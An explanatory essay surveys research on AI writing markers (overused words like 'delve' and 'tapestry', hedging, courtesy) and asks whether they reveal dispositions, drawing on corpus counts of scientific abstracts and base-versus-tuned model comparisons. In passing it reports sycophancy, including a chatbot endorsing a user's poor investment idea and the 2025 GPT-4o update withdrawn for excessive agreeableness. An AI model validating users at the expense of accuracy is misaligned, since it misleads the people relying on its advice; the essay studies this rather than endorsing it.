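# Do the distinctive words and hedges of AI-written text reveal deeper differences in disposition?

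## What would it mean for wording to signal a disposition?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Readers often recognise their writing, which uses some words far more often than human prose does, qualifies its claims, and is courteous and quick to agree. Linguists have counted these habits in some detail. AI safety researchers have tested how the same systems behave, such as whether they flatter users and how they choose between gambles. How far the counts predict the behaviour remains an open question. The answer matters in practice because counting words takes very little effort compared with testing behaviour, which requires time and careful design.

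Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that restaurants are a safe investment, that she means to put her savings into a friend's, and that she would like an opinion. An answer in the familiar manner could run:

> Thank you for sharing this! You're right that a restaurant can be a safe investment. Before you commit, it may be worth delving into the accounts.

"Delving" is a stock word of chatbots, so it suggests that a machine wrote the answer, but it is hard to infer anything else from it. The hedge "may be worth" could reflect real uncertainty, caution where money is at stake, or a habit so general that it would appear even in a statement of settled fact, such as the boiling point of water. The thanks could equally reflect a friendly character or a company's decision about tone. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in its post *The persona selection model* that it trains Claude to respond warmly.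 The agreement looks the most revealing, since restaurants are a poor place for savings, but one answer cannot show whether the model is following the user's opinion or has the facts wrong. To find out, someone would have to ask again as a user who calls restaurants dangerous, and see whether the model changes its answer.

A *marker* is a countable feature of wording, such as a word, a hedge or a polite formula, that is more frequent in model text than in a stated comparison text. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "possibly" or "it seems". A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, measured by what a model does rather than how it sounds. Measuring disposition by wording would make the inquiry circular, because a researcher who scored models as sycophantic for writing "you're right" would inevitably find that the phrase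 correlates with sycophancy.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested for it by giving a model a moral dilemma, then presenting it again with a contrary opinion from the user and checking whether the model's answer changed. Because these dilemmas have no correct answer, the test measures conformity better than lost accuracy. *Risk attitude* is how much expected gain a decision-maker will give up to avoid uncertainty. Someone who takes a certain 40 dollars over a coin toss for 100 gives up ten dollars of expected gain, which shows some aversion to risk. The study measured risk-taking with the Columbia Card Task, a psychology test in which the player chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards add to the score and bad cards reduce it. Both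 tests score the model's choices and do not count hedges or courtesies.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and a marker or a disposition could enter at any of them. They first train a network on an enormous body of text to predict how each passage continues. The resulting *base model* has no settled manner, since good prediction requires it to continue a legal brief in one voice and a forum quarrel in another. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the man putting his own ambition first and writing a lukewarm reference. To produce that, the model needs some representation of what such a person wants. Marks and colleagues use the word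 *persona* for a character that a model can write as. A persona in this sense is a set of traits and manners that tend to vary together.

A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if the input looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful machine. Developers get better results from *post-training*, which is all the training that comes after the base model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. The first stage is instruction tuning, in which the developer fine-tunes the base model, or trains it further, on a smaller, chosen set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. An older model's verbal habits can pass to a newer one this way. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers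 more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

Many of those scores are based on human judgement. People compare answers and pick the better one. Developers commonly train a *reward model* on these choices to score new answers as the raters would, then train the assistant to score well on it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the compared answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early and influential example, used demonstrations and human comparisons to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The two models have the same architecture and differ only in the fine-tuning on human data, so any difference between them in manner or conduct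 must come from that fine-tuning.

A rater's choice applies to a whole answer, so training reinforces the answer's phrasing, including any thanks and hedges, along with whatever made people prefer it. This happens whether they preferred the answer for its sound advice or because it flattered them.

### Three ways to connect a marker with behaviour

The connection may be *cosmetic*, meaning that the marker varies independently of behaviour. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written peer reviews, defines style as the part of a text that can change without fundamentally changing its core meaning, from the choice of synonyms to boilerplate phrases. Developers treat some markers this way. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, part of an online textbook on these training methods, distinguishes the word sequences that a model repeats from its behaviours, and mentions pipelines that strip phrases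 such as "Certainly" from the training data. Nobody expects removing "Certainly" to make a model more honest or more reckless. However, the lecture adds that this work happens inside the leading laboratories and that the public literature had barely explored it by mid-2026, so there is little published evidence for that expectation.

The second possibility is a *common cause*, where the same training produces both the marker and the disposition. For example, when raters reward agreeable answers, the model may learn both warm phrases and a habit of giving way. The cause could also come earlier, in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. Pushing the activity along one of these directions strengthens that trait in the output. Directions taken from early checkpoints of the base model still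 steered the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on four traits. The paper concludes that post-training strengthens or weakens existing personas rather than creating them. One fairly small model cannot establish that in general, but the result does mean that a marker and a disposition may already be linked before raters score any answers.

The relation is *causal* if training the style itself changes the behaviour. We might expect this because, according to Marks and colleagues, training a model to give a certain answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states, as though the assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Training on vocabulary had changed what the model said about the world. By the same reasoning, training a model on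 deferential phrases could make it more like a deferential person, who also gives way on matters of fact. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully their account explains assistant behaviour.

The three relations predict different results, as the table shows.

| Relation | Comparing many models | Training only the wording | Changing what raters reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | Marker and behaviour vary independently | Behaviour stays as it was | Either can move without the other |
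| Common cause | Marker and behaviour rise and fall together | Behaviour stays as it was | Both move |
| Causal | Marker and behaviour rise and fall together | Behaviour moves as well | Both move |

A survey of many models can therefore count against the cosmetic reading, but it cannot show whether wording and disposition share a cause or one affects the other. Only the experiment that trains the wording alone can show that, and it is hard to run because changing the wording can also change the claim. A researcher who rewrites "No, that is wrong" to sound warmer may end up with "That's an understandable view, though some would disagree", which is also a weaker correction. Training on such pairs would teach the model to correct people less, and the result would look like an effect of style. To avoid this, the rewritten examples have to keep every claim at its original strength.

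The answer may also differ between markers. "Delve" could be cosmetic while warmth shares a cause with sycophancy. Even when a marker and a disposition share a cause, the marker is useful for prediction only as long as nobody changes it directly. For example, if a developer filtered out warm phrases without changing the reward that encouraged both warmth and sycophancy, the model would still be sycophantic, but its wording would no longer signal it.

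### How strong a signal is

To say that a marker "goes with" a disposition leaves open how much anyone learns from seeing it. Statisticians express this with the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a marker and sycophancy:

likelihood ratio = P(marker | sycophantic) ÷ P(marker | not sycophantic)

Multiplying the prior odds of sycophancy by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the marker. A marker *signals* the disposition to the extent that the ratio differs from 1.

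Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of models are sycophantic, and that a stock polite phrase appears in the text of 95% of the sycophantic models and 90% of the others. The prior odds that a model is sycophantic are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Seeing the phrase multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.06, which gives odds of 0.45 and a probability of about 31%. The phrase is very weak evidence of sycophancy because it is almost as common in the other models. Its absence would be more informative, since the ratio is then 0.05 ÷ 0.10 and the probability falls from 30% to about 18%, but fewer than one model in ten lacks the phrase. If the phrase instead appeared in 60% of the sycophantic models and 20% of the others, seeing it would raise the probability to 56%.

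Combining markers helps less than one might hope, because markers that come out of the same training don't supply independent evidence. Ten independent markers, each with a ratio of 1.06, would together raise the probability from 30% to roughly 42%. If all ten are by-products of one rater preference, they count as only one marker, and the probability rises only to 31%.

The same formula can still be excellent evidence that a model, rather than a person, wrote a text. In the example, 91.5% of all models use it. If only 5% of human writers do, the likelihood ratio for model over human authorship is about 18. A marker that all models share can therefore be very useful for identifying AI-written text, even though it cannot distinguish one model from another.

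So it matters what a study compares. Most counts of chatbot vocabulary compare models with people, which helps determine whether a model wrote a text. Comparing one model with another comes closer to the question of dispositions. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) gave a range of models the same prompts on topics such as climate and health misinformation. Safety disclaimers opened 46% of the texts by Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4 Mini. If a text came from one of these two models, an opening disclaimer would be almost conclusive evidence that Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote it, with a likelihood ratio of about 230. Finding out whether Claude 4.5 Haiku also gives safer advice would require testing the advice itself.

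Comparing *a model with its own earlier version* holds more of the background constant. Sometimes the change in style is so large that it would be odd to treat it as a sign of character. In texts on health misinformation, Rudnicka and Juzek counted about 2,600 contractions ("don't", "it's") per million words from the 2024 Claude Haiku and about 30,600 from Claude 4.5 Haiku. In another case, style and behaviour changed together. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become noticeably more sycophantic. Some expert testers had remarked on its tone and style before the launch, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and its other measurements looked good. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI's early assessment said probably favoured agreeable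 answers. This is consistent with a common cause for the changes in style and behaviour, but doesn't prove one, because the update combined several changes and nobody trained the tone separately.

### Word use and personality in people

The habit of reading character from wording comes from dealing with people, and even there the evidence supports it only weakly. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (2022) pooled 31 samples with 85,724 participants and correlated 52 categories of words with the five broad personality traits. With people's own reports of their personality, the strongest correlations ran from .08 to .14, and all 52 categories together explained on average 5.1% of the variation. With observers' ratings, the strongest ran from .18 to .39, and the categories explained 38.5%. Wording is thus much more closely related to the impression people make than to how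 they describe themselves. In the paper's supplement, people who used more tentative words rated themselves as slightly less conscientious (a correlation of −.06), while observers rated them as more conscientious (+.13). Words of assent, such as "yes" and "OK", correlated with agreeableness at .03 in self-reports and .11 in observers' ratings. The observer figures come from only five samples with 1,637 people, and self-reports are also imperfect measures of character. Still, a reader who finds a hedging chatbot careful may be relying on a rule of thumb that works poorly for humans.

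There are further reasons for doubt when the writer is a trained model. Psychologists accept word use as a personality variable because, as *Linguistic measures of personality in group discussions* explains, it is typically stable over time and consistent across situations. A single version of a model may well meet that standard. When Rudnicka and Juzek ran the 2023 model Mistral-7B again in 2026, its profile of common words was close to the one in texts from 2024. But the next version need not resemble it, as the contractions show, and a developer can change a phrase without changing anything else. A person's words and conduct, by contrast, develop through the same experiences, and no one can change the words so quickly.

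Han and colleagues tested whether traits predict behaviour in models as they do in people, using answers to personality questionnaires rather than markers in wording. Across 12 assistants, only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people predicts, where chance would give 50%. Telling a model to adopt an agreeable persona sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness but barely changed its sycophancy score. In the largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, however, 82% of the links matched the human direction, significantly more than chance. The match may improve in larger models, though GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 68% and 64%, did not differ significantly from chance.

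## Which words and manners do models overuse, and by how much?

Calculating a marker's likelihood ratio requires its frequency in both model text and comparison text. The largest counts come from scientific abstracts. Researchers publish more than a million a year in biomedicine alone, and those published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 show how scientists wrote without it.

### Counting excess words

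Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, the main public database of biomedical papers. Using a method from epidemiology, they projected how often each word would appear based on earlier years and subtracted that from how often it did appear. Epidemiologists estimate a pandemic's death toll in the same way, by subtracting the projected number of deaths from the actual number.

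For each word and each year, they first measured the share of abstracts that contain the word at least once. They then projected the share for 2024 from those for 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected it:

expected share = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

The formula extends the growth between 2021 and 2022 for two more years. If a word was becoming rarer, the researchers set the growth to zero, so the expected share never drops below the share in 2022. This makes the estimate cautious, because a higher expected share leaves less of the observed share to attribute to chatbots.

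In 2024, the share of PubMed abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so this amounts to roughly 78,000 extra abstracts with the word. If authors who worked without a chatbot used "potential" at the projected rate, the excess must come from abstracts that went through one, which means at least 5.2% of abstracts did. The true figure is probably much higher, because some model-assisted abstracts do not contain "potential" and others would have contained it anyway.

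A little algebra shows what the gap measures. Let *f* be the share of abstracts that went through a model, *m* the chance that such an abstract contains the word, and *q* the chance that any other abstract does. Then:

observed share = *f* × *m* + (1 − *f*) × *q*

gap = observed share − *q* = *f* × (*m* − *q*)

Since *m* − *q* cannot exceed 1, *f* must be at least as large as the gap. But the gap depends on both how many authors use models and how much more often models use the word. If 13.5% of abstracts went through a model, a gap of 0.052 means that using a model raised the chance of an abstract containing "potential" by about 39 percentage points. If 30% did, the increase was about 17 points.

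Kobak and colleagues also divided the observed share by the expected one, a ratio that highlights rare words. "Delves" was 28 times as common as projected, "underscores" 13.8 times and "showcasing" 10.7 times. Such ratios made these words famous, but few abstracts contain them. In Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*, the linguist Mark Liberman found "delve" or an inflection of it in 0.59% of PubMed records for the first part of 2024, up from 0.035% in 2022. Ratios can also mislead in comparisons between fields. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that the share of publications with "delve" grew by 3,700% in materials science between 2022 and 2024. But the word was most common in business and in the arts and humanities, at 1.67% of publications, because authors there already used it more.

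No single word gives a large lower bound, so Kobak and colleagues combined words into sets. They counted the abstracts with at least one word from a set, projected that share in the same way, and measured the gap between the actual and projected shares. One set contained 291 fairly rare style words. The other contained ten common words, such as "across", "crucial" and "notably", which they picked by hand to make the gap as large as possible. The sets had no words in common but gave similar gaps, 13.6 and 13.4 percentage points. The average implies that at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024 were processed with a model, or about 200,000 papers a year.

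Choosing the words that rose most could also pick up ordinary changes in word choice. Liberman raised this doubt about the 2024 preprint of the study, which put the bound at 10%. He noted that authors had been moving from "investigate" to "explore" for about 25 years, and that "delve" had been gaining on "explore" since 2009. The best reply is that when the same calculation is run on 2013 to 2019, no word exceeds its projection by even one percentage point, whereas in 2024 "potential" exceeded its projection by more than five.

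The kind of excess word changed as well. Use of "Ebola" surged in 2015 and "Zika" in 2017. In 2021, 190 words passed the researchers' threshold for excess use, and almost all the excess words of the pandemic years were content words, which describe a paper's subject, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, 454 words passed the threshold. The researchers sorted the excess words by hand without seeing which year each came from, and classed 379 of those from 2024 as style words, which could appear in a paper on almost any topic. Two-thirds of the style words were verbs, while nearly four-fifths of the content words were nouns. A new disease is unlikely to make people use "underscores" and "notably" more often, so a change in how they write is a much more likely explanation.

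The bound was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan, and it reached 41% for computational papers from China. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together, and 25% for the journal *Sensors*. These figures are poor evidence of who uses models most, because authors choose which of a model's words to keep. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words.

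The method also can't distinguish authors who used a model from those who picked up a word by reading model text. Kobak and colleagues expect the second effect to be much smaller and slower. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the computational linguist Tom Juzek warns that people jump to conclusions about AI's influence on language, and that causality is hard to show. The abstracts are good evidence that models have changed scientific prose, but they only indirectly measure how any one model writes.

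### Text straight from the model

Researchers who want to measure a model's habits without human editing have to generate the text themselves. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) began with 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs and film scripts. The researchers gave each model the first 500 words or so of a text, asked it for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the author's next 500 words, so that topic and genre were the same in both. After they removed refusals and unusably short answers, 8,290 texts had continuations from all six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3.

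They then counted 66 features of grammar and rhetoric from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. The table gives GPT-4o's rate for five of them as a multiple of the human rate. The examples in it are invented.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "*Smiling at the crowd*, she sat down" | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That he resigned* surprised us" | 2.6 |
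| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "the *reduction* of waste" | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | "*clear and simple* rules" | 1.9 |
| Passive with no agent | "The window was broken" | about 0.5 |

The resulting prose is dense and full of nouns, even when the prompt is a film script. The tuned versions of Llama 3 also overused every feature in the table except the last, a shortfall the paper reports only for GPT-4o. The base versions stayed much closer to human rates.

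Vocabulary differed even more. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, "tapestry" at 155 times and "intricate" at 119 times. The tuned 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used "unease" at 63 times the human rate and "palpable" at 47 times. A single text can inflate these ratios. One version of Llama 3 used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times. "Tapestry", however, appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's continuations, across all kinds of writing.

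Models also repeat set phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a wider range of words and phrases than models do. The sequence "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its larger collection of model text and 870 times in the human one. These are raw counts, so models used the phrase about three times as often only if the two collections are about the same length.

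A model can bring these habits into a text it is only supposed to correct. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written by models had 50% fewer pronouns and 33% more adjectives than essays written by people. Even when asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. People revising an essay typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. An author who asks only for light edits may therefore get back a noticeably less personal text, which helps explain how model vocabulary spread through abstracts that scientists drafted themselves.

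### Whether models hedge more than people

When researchers count hedges in English prose, they more often find fewer in model text than in human text, even though chatbots have a reputation for caution and the invented answer about the restaurant hedged its advice.

*SciZoom* (2026) measured how often ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", appeared in abstracts from machine-learning conferences. After chatbots came into use, their combined rate fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Stock phrases spread over the same period. For example, "existing methods often" became about six times as common, after adjusting for the larger number of recent abstracts. According to the paper, the drop in hedges is consistent with models removing caution from drafts, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as researchers becoming more confident in their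 results.

The paper limits its claim to machine learning and language processing, with good reason, because hedging varies by field. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, to look for hedges and boosters (words that strengthen a claim, such as "clearly") in articles from many fields. Nearly all articles in most fields contained hedges, but fewer did in *Electronics* and in the mathematics journal *Fractal and Fractional*, perhaps because proofs don't need words like "possibly". Boosters were more common where hedges were rarer. A model that writes about mathematics could therefore seem bolder than people in general even if it hedges as much as mathematicians do.

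Essays show the same pattern as the abstracts. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which human writing had more epistemic constructions (phrases that show the writer's stance on a claim) than AI writing. Reinhart and colleagues cite a similar result for ChatGPT-4.

The difference is larger in broadcast debate, but harder to interpret. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* compared answers by speakers on the BBC programme *Question Time* with answers that a model wrote in their place. The real speakers used phrases such as "I think" far more often (an effect size of 0.87, where the maximum is 1), while the use of "should" and "must" did not differ significantly. "I think" can weaken a claim, but the paper treats it as a sign that the speaker holds a position, as people in a political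 debate naturally do. Models also use fewer pronouns in general, so they might avoid "I think" because it is personal, not because it is cautious.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) is the study closest to ordinary chat. People and models tried to persuade quiz-takers, and the people used hedging words about 40% more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. But persuasion rewards a confident tone, so the same models might hedge more when a user asks whether to invest her savings.

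Some results run in the opposite direction. Reinhart and colleagues found that both GPT-4o models used downtoners such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people, while every version of Llama 3 used them less. Downtoners don't always express uncertainty, since someone can be certain that a glass is nearly empty. *Evaluating LLMs' grammatical error correction performance in learner Chinese* found a Chinese phrase meaning "may" 67 times in model text and 7 times in learners' texts. The difference was statistically significant, but learners may avoid a construction that fluent writers would use freely.

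The common belief is wrong for several kinds of English prose, and the direction of the difference varies across models and languages. Chatbots can still sound cautious without using many hedges. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more negations and adverbial clauses in model versions of scientific text, and describes the sentences as more elaborated or qualified. For example, "Although the sample was small, the treatment worked" qualifies its claim without any of the ten hedges that *SciZoom* counted. Opening disclaimers like those Rudnicka and Juzek counted may also contribute, since a single warning can make a whole answer seem careful while adding almost nothing to a count of "may" and "possibly".

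Models also penalise hedging when they judge other people's writing. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash review 504 papers in versions that differed in confidence. Adding hedges to a confident version lowered the scores from all three models. Adding boosters to a hesitant version lowered the scores further. Models may not write the way they prefer others to write, but authors who revise their papers to please such a reviewer would have a reason to cut their hedges.

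### Courtesy and agreement

Thanks and compliments hardly appear in these collections, because most of the texts don't address a particular person. Scientists don't speak to their readers in abstracts, and an author who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph will usually leave out the "Certainly!" before it. Reinhart and colleagues found one stock assistant phrase almost by accident. The smaller tuned Llama 3 used "continuation" at 52 times the human rate, partly because it sometimes began by announcing that the continuation of the text would follow.

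The study's clearest evidence about manners is that the tuned models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. The collection includes film scripts and fiction, so the models were avoiding coarse language even in genres where characters swear.

Most research on AI-generated language has dealt with vocabulary and meaning, according to *"It is important to consult" a linguist*, which also cites several studies in which model text was more positive or neutral in sentiment than human text. Sentiment is a rough substitute for politeness, since a sentence like "I'm sorry for your loss" is polite but not cheerful. The sentiment findings also vary. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* found more words related to anger in the models' scientific prose and more words of trust, such as "confirm" and "support", in the originals, but this pattern did not recur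 in a second set of model-paraphrased texts.

Agreement is even harder to count fairly. A chatbot can write "you're right" only after a user has expressed a view, so its rate depends on how often users express views and how often they are right. A fair comparison would give the same messages to people and to models. None of the studies above did this, so they provide no figure for the overuse of thanks, praise or agreement that is comparable to the 155 for "tapestry".

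### How the favoured words have changed

The best-known markers became less common in scientific abstracts soon after researchers pointed them out. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked monthly word frequencies in about 1.3 million abstracts on the preprint server arXiv. "Delve" and "intricate" became more common until about March 2024, then declined. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, continued to rise, while "is" and "are", which it uses less than people do, continued to fall. Few readers would suspect a chatbot because of the word "significant", so writers had little reason to remove it.

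Another research group had attributed the decline of "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have caused a later drop, and that authors probably changed their abstracts because such words had gained a bad reputation. The timing supports them, but only for the start of the decline. Authors could also cut down on these words easily. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o Mini to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing", it used them less, though it did not stop entirely. This matters for inferring a model's character from its vocabulary, because authors can make a word rarer in print without any change in the model.

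Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, extended the count to 2025 using the full text of 2.5 million papers. After grouping the inflections of each word, they tested whether the trends of 14,484 words changed after 2022. They found a lasting surge in 796 words, led by "underscore", "emphasize" and "establish". Another 199 declined, including plain words such as "good", "show" and "happen". A further 71 rose and then fell. The clearest case is "delve", which peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025, and "realm" and "intricate" followed a similar course. The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics. Bekkerman and colleagues consider the fall of "delve" consistent with both newer models and public awareness, and annual figures cannot separate the two.

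A word can remain common after the press identifies it as a sign of AI writing. Press reports were listing "underscores" alongside "delves" by mid-2024, yet *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found "underscores" in 22.8% of the 2025 articles from MDPI, a large open-access publisher, compared with 0.8% in 2021. "Enhance" appeared in 65.3% of the 2025 articles, more than twice its share in 2021.

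Researchers can't tell from word counts in published papers whether the newest models still write "delve", because people may have edited the text. To find out, they have to generate text from successive versions of a model, as Rudnicka and Juzek did to count contractions in Claude Haiku's output.

The web, like the abstracts, mixes human and model text in changing proportions. When the Pew Research Center ran an AI detector on 10,000 webpages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Pew separately counted AI-typical vocabulary, using a list of 27 words and phrases that still included "delve" and "tapestry" alongside everyday words such as "key" and "valuable". A rise in the use of these words could come from chatbots writing more pages, chatbots using the words more heavily, or people adopting them.

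Asking a chatbot to name its own markers is an unreliable way to update such a list. ChatGPT named "moreover", "furthermore" and "importantly" as typical of language models, but all three became less common in MDPI's articles between 2021 and 2025.

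## Where does the overuse come from?

When Reinhart and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3, the base models stayed close to human rates and the tuned ones did not, so much of the overuse probably enters during post-training. It matters which stage of post-training is responsible. If raters' choices put "underscore" into a model's prose, the word has the same origin as everything else that raters reward, which may include agreeing with the user. But the word would be very weak evidence about the model's conduct if it came from a batch of example answers that happened to contain it.

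### The candidate causes

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, studied 21 words, including "delves" and "intricate", that had surged in PubMed abstracts for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than scientists did. They list six possible causes, several of which could operate at once. The words might be common in the base model's training text, or in the sample dialogues that developers use for fine-tuning. The network's architecture might favour them, or a surrounding algorithm might, such as the one that splits text into pieces. The model might associate the words with science and so produce them when asked for scientific prose. Or human raters might prefer answers that contain them.

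Developers keep their training data secret, so Juzek and Ward looked at arXiv abstracts, news and Wikipedia, the kinds of text that models probably learn from. The 21 words were far rarer there than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also tested a popular theory that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common. They found no support for it in a collection of texts from national varieties of English, but the collection has only about a million words for most varieties. In PubMed abstracts from 2020, "delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words. At a similar rate, a million-word sample would contain one instance or none, so the test could easily miss a real difference between varieties.

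To test whether the architecture causes the overuse, they compared Llama 2-Base with Llama 2-Chat, which has the same architecture but has also gone through fine-tuning and RLHF. They ran both models on 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions of them, and measured entropy per word, roughly how uncertain a model is about what comes next. The base model was about equally uncertain with both (1.616 for the human abstracts, 1.633 for ChatGPT's), while the chat model was less uncertain with ChatGPT's (0.886, against 1.051 for the human abstracts). This points to post-training rather than the architecture, but some feature of ChatGPT's prose other than the 21 words could have produced the same result.

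The researchers' first attempt to test raters directly was inconclusive. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the plain version about 58% of the time, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots. Participants showed no significant preference in the other pairs. The researchers had also required ChatGPT to use particular words whether or not they suited the content, which probably made some of those abstracts worse.

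### One model before and after post-training

Juzek and Ward (2025) used a better design in the follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue from the first half. The base model produced 2.3 million words and the tuned one 2.2 million. From the base model to the tuned one, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words, the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2.

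The percentages behind these figures are less precise than they look. A rate of 0.6 per million corresponds to only one or two occurrences in the base model's whole output, so the 8,342% rise for "nuanced" could have been half or double that by chance. "Radar" also rose sharply, because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model stayed on topic. But the overall pattern is robust. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more frequent in Instruct's output than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Of 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of chatbots, 28 were on the list.

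Juzek and Ward attribute the change mainly to learning from human feedback, which for Llama 3 means DPO. Base and Instruct also differ in instruction tuning, safety training and training to use software tools, but they argue that none of these is known to cause overuse of words. That assumption was reasonable at the time, but later work makes it doubtful.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". To find out when such habits arise, Parikh tested open models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After instruction tuning, it was the top answer, at 14%. DPO reduced the share to 7%, and further reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. Across 96 similar prompts (such as "Name a tree"), the share of answers that matched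 the most popular answer among all models rose from 23% to 54% with instruction tuning and barely changed afterwards. In this model, most of the convergence came from instruction tuning, the stage that Juzek and Ward set aside, and preference training partly reversed the rise in "serendipity".

The inclination was already partly present in base models. When Parikh compared the probabilities that these models gave to about six leading candidates per question, the eventual favourite came first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Word frequency does not explain this well, since the favourite was the most common word among the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. One-word answers are very different from prose, but these results show that comparing Base with Instruct cannot by itself reveal which stage produced a habit.

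Other markers suggest that the overuse may have no single cause. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin "not X, but" construction in 12 open checkpoints, including base models and versions trained with instruction tuning and DPO. Ten of the 12 used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human text and between 2.4 and 8.7 in commercial models. Ordinary post-training did not produce this overuse in small open models, so it must come from something more specific to the commercial ones. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that the rate of em dashes varies between providers, and that GPT-4.1 still wrote 9.1 per 1,000 words when told to avoid them. The paper interprets this as a signature of a company's whole post-training process, from the choice of examples to the reward model.

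### What raters chose

Juzek and Ward's 2025 paper adds an experiment that imitates the rating stage, because a before-and-after comparison cannot show that people like the words. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set. They scored every version by how many words from their list it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of about the same length. They discarded any version containing one of the 21 most notorious words, including "realm" and "delve", because readers might have reacted to those as signs of a chatbot. So the result applies only to less famous markers.

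One study recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in such countries. Participants preferred the version with more of the overused words by 52.4% to 47.6%.

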